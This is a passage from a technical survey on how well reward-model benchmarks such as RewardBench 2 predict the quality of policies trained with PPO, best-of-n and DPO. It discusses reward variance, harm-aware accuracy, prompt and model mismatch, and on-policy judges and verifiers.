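The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Some of this similarity may arise because the researchers report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then declined would still look good.

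Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmark score and PPO result. Without the three reward models trained on reversed labels, the correlation is about −0.7, because the reward models with the highest scores were among the mismatched ones. A developer could have used the benchmark to rule out the three reversed-label models, but picking the highest scorer from the rest would have been the wrong choice.

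The runs with reversed labels also resemble an extreme change of raters, since the prompts and answers stayed the same. The worst run left the policy 16 points below its starting level. Real raters would rarely reverse so many judgments, so this drop shows how much damage wrong labels can do rather than the effect of a typical change of raters.

### Which mismatch did more damage?

The ranges above combine different training settings. Some of the reward models were trained with the same learning rate and one pass through their data, so comparing them is fairer. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of preference pairs, and the PPO prompts came from Tulu. Two rows are each an average of two reward models.

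| Built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.5 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |

Building the reward model on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu lowered the trained policy's score by 3.5 points with one dataset and 5.2 with the other. Training it on Skywork's pairs instead of Tulu's lowered the score by 1.4 points. The model mismatch therefore had a larger effect than the change in data, even though both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

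*RewardBench 2* describes the Skywork case as a mismatch of prompts, but the datasets also differed in other ways. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and some of its answers came from the model that became the starting policy. Skywork's 80,000 pairs came from existing datasets. The loss of 1.4 points could therefore come from new prompts, new answers, different labels or less data.

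In the model mismatch, the prompts, answers and labels stayed the same but the model trained on them changed, so it is not a shift in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data can disagree about unfamiliar answers when their pretraining differs, and something similar may have happened here.

The model mismatch doesn't show up in best-of-16 results because best-of-16 only requires the reward model to rank 16 fixed answers well. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores and on the scores of answers that the policy would write only after training. The data mismatch lowered the best-of-16 result by about 4 points, but it didn't show up in the benchmark score, since the reward model trained on Skywork's pairs scored higher than those trained on Tulu's.

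### Earlier comparisons with human votes

In the main comparison of benchmark scores with people's opinions of the trained policies, Frick and colleagues (2024) chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen one and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Arena then compared the nine copies without knowing which was which.

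The best copy reached an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the untrained model, which is equivalent to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. Scores on the paper's own benchmark, PPE, correlated at 0.77 with the policies' Arena scores.

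Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate: a 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures before choosing the best ones. All nine reward models were already strong, so despite its negative result here, RewardBench might still separate strong models from weak ones.

PPE had another advantage in this test. Most of the training prompts came from Arena, and Arena's users supplied both PPE's human votes and the final verdicts on the policies. The benchmark therefore matched the outcome in both prompts and raters. Its success suggests that such a match helps, but this test can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the raters.

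Also in 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to policies of quite different quality. The problem has persisted in the newer reward models that replaced the ones in both studies.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can fail to predict how well the trained policy turns out, partly because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly.

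Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each a quarter of the time.

| Answer | True quality | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Reward model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while reward model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. But policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes the policy in proportion to how far each score lies from the policy's average score, which is 0.5 under both reward models. For answer A, the difference is 0.03 with the first reward model and 0.45 with the second. If the training can adjust each answer's probability separately, true quality at first rises 12 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

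For a simplified policy, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive a bound that expresses the same idea:

$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]}$$

*V* is the policy's average score, and its gradient determines the size of each training step. *B* is a constant that depends on how the policy represents answers. If scores barely vary across the policy's own answers, the step must be small.

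Multiplying reward model 1's scores by 15 would solve the problem in this example, and developers often rescale rewards during training. But if they rescale a whole batch at once, the policy will still learn much less from a prompt whose answers all get similar scores than from the other prompts in the batch.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the answers of the language models in a benchmark and still give one policy's answers almost the same score. No benchmark with a fixed set of answers can measure this for every policy. Low variance could partly explain why the reward models built on Llama Instruct did badly with a Tulu policy, but the published experiments don't test this.

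### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on policy gradient training.

| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training makes the bad answer more common |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
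| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless it is the best answer | The answer becomes rarer anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time | The answer contributes little to each update |
| A common middling answer gets a low score | Sometimes helpful | The policy moves towards the best answer instead |

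The last case is the most surprising. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A middling answer is worth 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad answers worth −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward is therefore 0. Training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

$$\text{best: } 0.05 \times (1-0) = 0.05 \qquad\qquad \text{middling: } 0.5 \times (0.8-0) = 0.4$$

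The middling answer gets eight times as much push as the best one, so it crowds out the best answer at first. If a mistaken reward model scores the middling answer at −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best answer then gets a push of 0.095, while the middling one gets −0.05 and becomes rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that a correct reward can delay the policy by any length of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

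The proof assumes a single prompt and answers that have nothing in common. When the best and the middling answer are very similar, a low score for the middling one can also keep the probability of the best one low, and the policy may never learn to produce it.

Rare errors can still ruin a long training run, because the guarantee that they are harmless weakens exponentially as training continues. In the earlier example, there was enough training for an overrated answer to go from 0.1% of the policy's answers to half. With typical values in the formula (*B* = 1, a reward error of 1 and a tolerance of 1%), the guarantee covers one unit of training time only if the total probability of the misjudged answers is below about one in a million. To cover a second unit, the limit is about 22,000 times lower.

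An experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B supports the idea that middling rewards can trap a policy. The model was trained to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other before training. When each instruction earned half the reward, the model learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit helped only when the policy happened to give enough fully correct answers early on.

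### An accuracy measure that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used this classification to define harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,\text{rejected}) < \max\big\{\,r(x,\text{chosen}),\ \bar V(x)\,\big\}$$

where V̄(x) is the average score of ten answers that the policy gives to the prompt. Suppose this average is 2, the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would make both answers rarer. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, both measures would count an error. The researchers also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was more likely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

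To test the measures, they trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model, both to label the test pairs and to measure how much each policy improved. The table shows rank correlations between accuracy and improvement, calculated from the published results. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

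| Policy | Accuracy on the RL prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on the RL prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted improvement somewhat better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies and about as well for the others. None of the measures predicted it well. With only 13 reward models, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 could be due to chance.

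### Do the prompts explain the difference?

For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor of improvement than accuracy on the RL prompts. For OLMo, the order was almost completely reversed. Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate reward models on prompts close to those they will use in RL. This is some of the most direct evidence that prompt shift matters for the final policy, but it has several weaknesses.

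The experiment rules out a change of raters, since ArmoRM supplied the labels for both tests. But the answers changed along with the prompts. On RewardBench 2, the reward model also has to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, and some of the wrong answers contain deliberate errors. A fairer test would collect answers to both sets of prompts from the same language models and present them in the same format.

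Even when measured on the RL prompts, ordinary accuracy had an average correlation of about zero with improvement. This may be because the UltraFeedback pairs contain other models' answers, so the test did not measure accuracy on the policy's own answers.

RewardBench 2, though less relevant, was also the better indicator of the worst reward model. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked sixth of the 13 on the RL prompts, with 82.8% accuracy, but second to last on RewardBench 2. Training against it made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy much worse, but it improved OLMo more than any of the other 12 reward models did. No single score could have predicted both outcomes, because the reward model's errors affected the policies differently.

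The same results cast doubt on the rule that a reward model should come from the same model family as the policy. Several of the 13 reward models belong to one Skywork series, some built on Llama and others on Qwen. The smaller Llama policy gained 0.390 with the reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.383 to 0.390 with those built on Qwen. The Qwen policy did not benefit from a shared family either. In the 2024 experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model built on InternLM2 7B improved the Llama policy, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B did not.

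These experiments use different algorithms, training settings and quality measures from the PPO runs, so they don't refute the large losses reported in *RewardBench 2*. They do show that a reward model and policy don't need to come from the same model family to get good results, and that sharing a family doesn't guarantee them. A short trial run with the actual policy is a better check than looking at which base model the reward model uses.

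### Judges trained on the policy's answers

If fixed test answers are part of the problem, training the judge on the policy's own answers might help. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used problems with known solutions to train a language model judge to reason about several answers and compare them, then used its verdicts as the reward for a policy. Judges trained on-policy led to better policies than judges trained off-policy. They also beat judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

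This links response shift to the quality of the final policy as well as to the judge's accuracy. But unfamiliar answers may not be the only cause. Another model's answers may also be too easy or too hard to judge, which would make them less useful for training the judge.

The researchers also compared three verifiers, which check a policy's answer against a reference solution. Like a preference model, a verifier supplies a reward that can be wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each verifier on two sets of problems, one with mostly numerical answers and one with complex expressions such as matrices and piecewise functions. Before training, the policy averaged 13.3% on a group of maths and science tests.

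| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Policy after training on simple answers | Policy after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a set of fixed rules | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

On complex answers, training with the verifier that agreed with people 82.7% of the time left the policy worse than before. Training with math-verify, which agreed with people only 6% of the time, improved it slightly. Math-verify scored so low because the test consists of 168 answers on which it and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed. Whenever o3 was right, math-verify was wrong, so their scores add up to 100%. The test shows which of the two is right more often when they disagree, but not how often each one errs on the answers that a policy typically gives.

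The choice of verifier changed the policy's result by less than 2 points on simple answers and by more than 22 on complex ones, with the same verifiers and starting policy in both cases. A verifier that is good enough for training on one set of problems can therefore be a poor choice for another, although this experiment, too, changed the prompts and the answers together.
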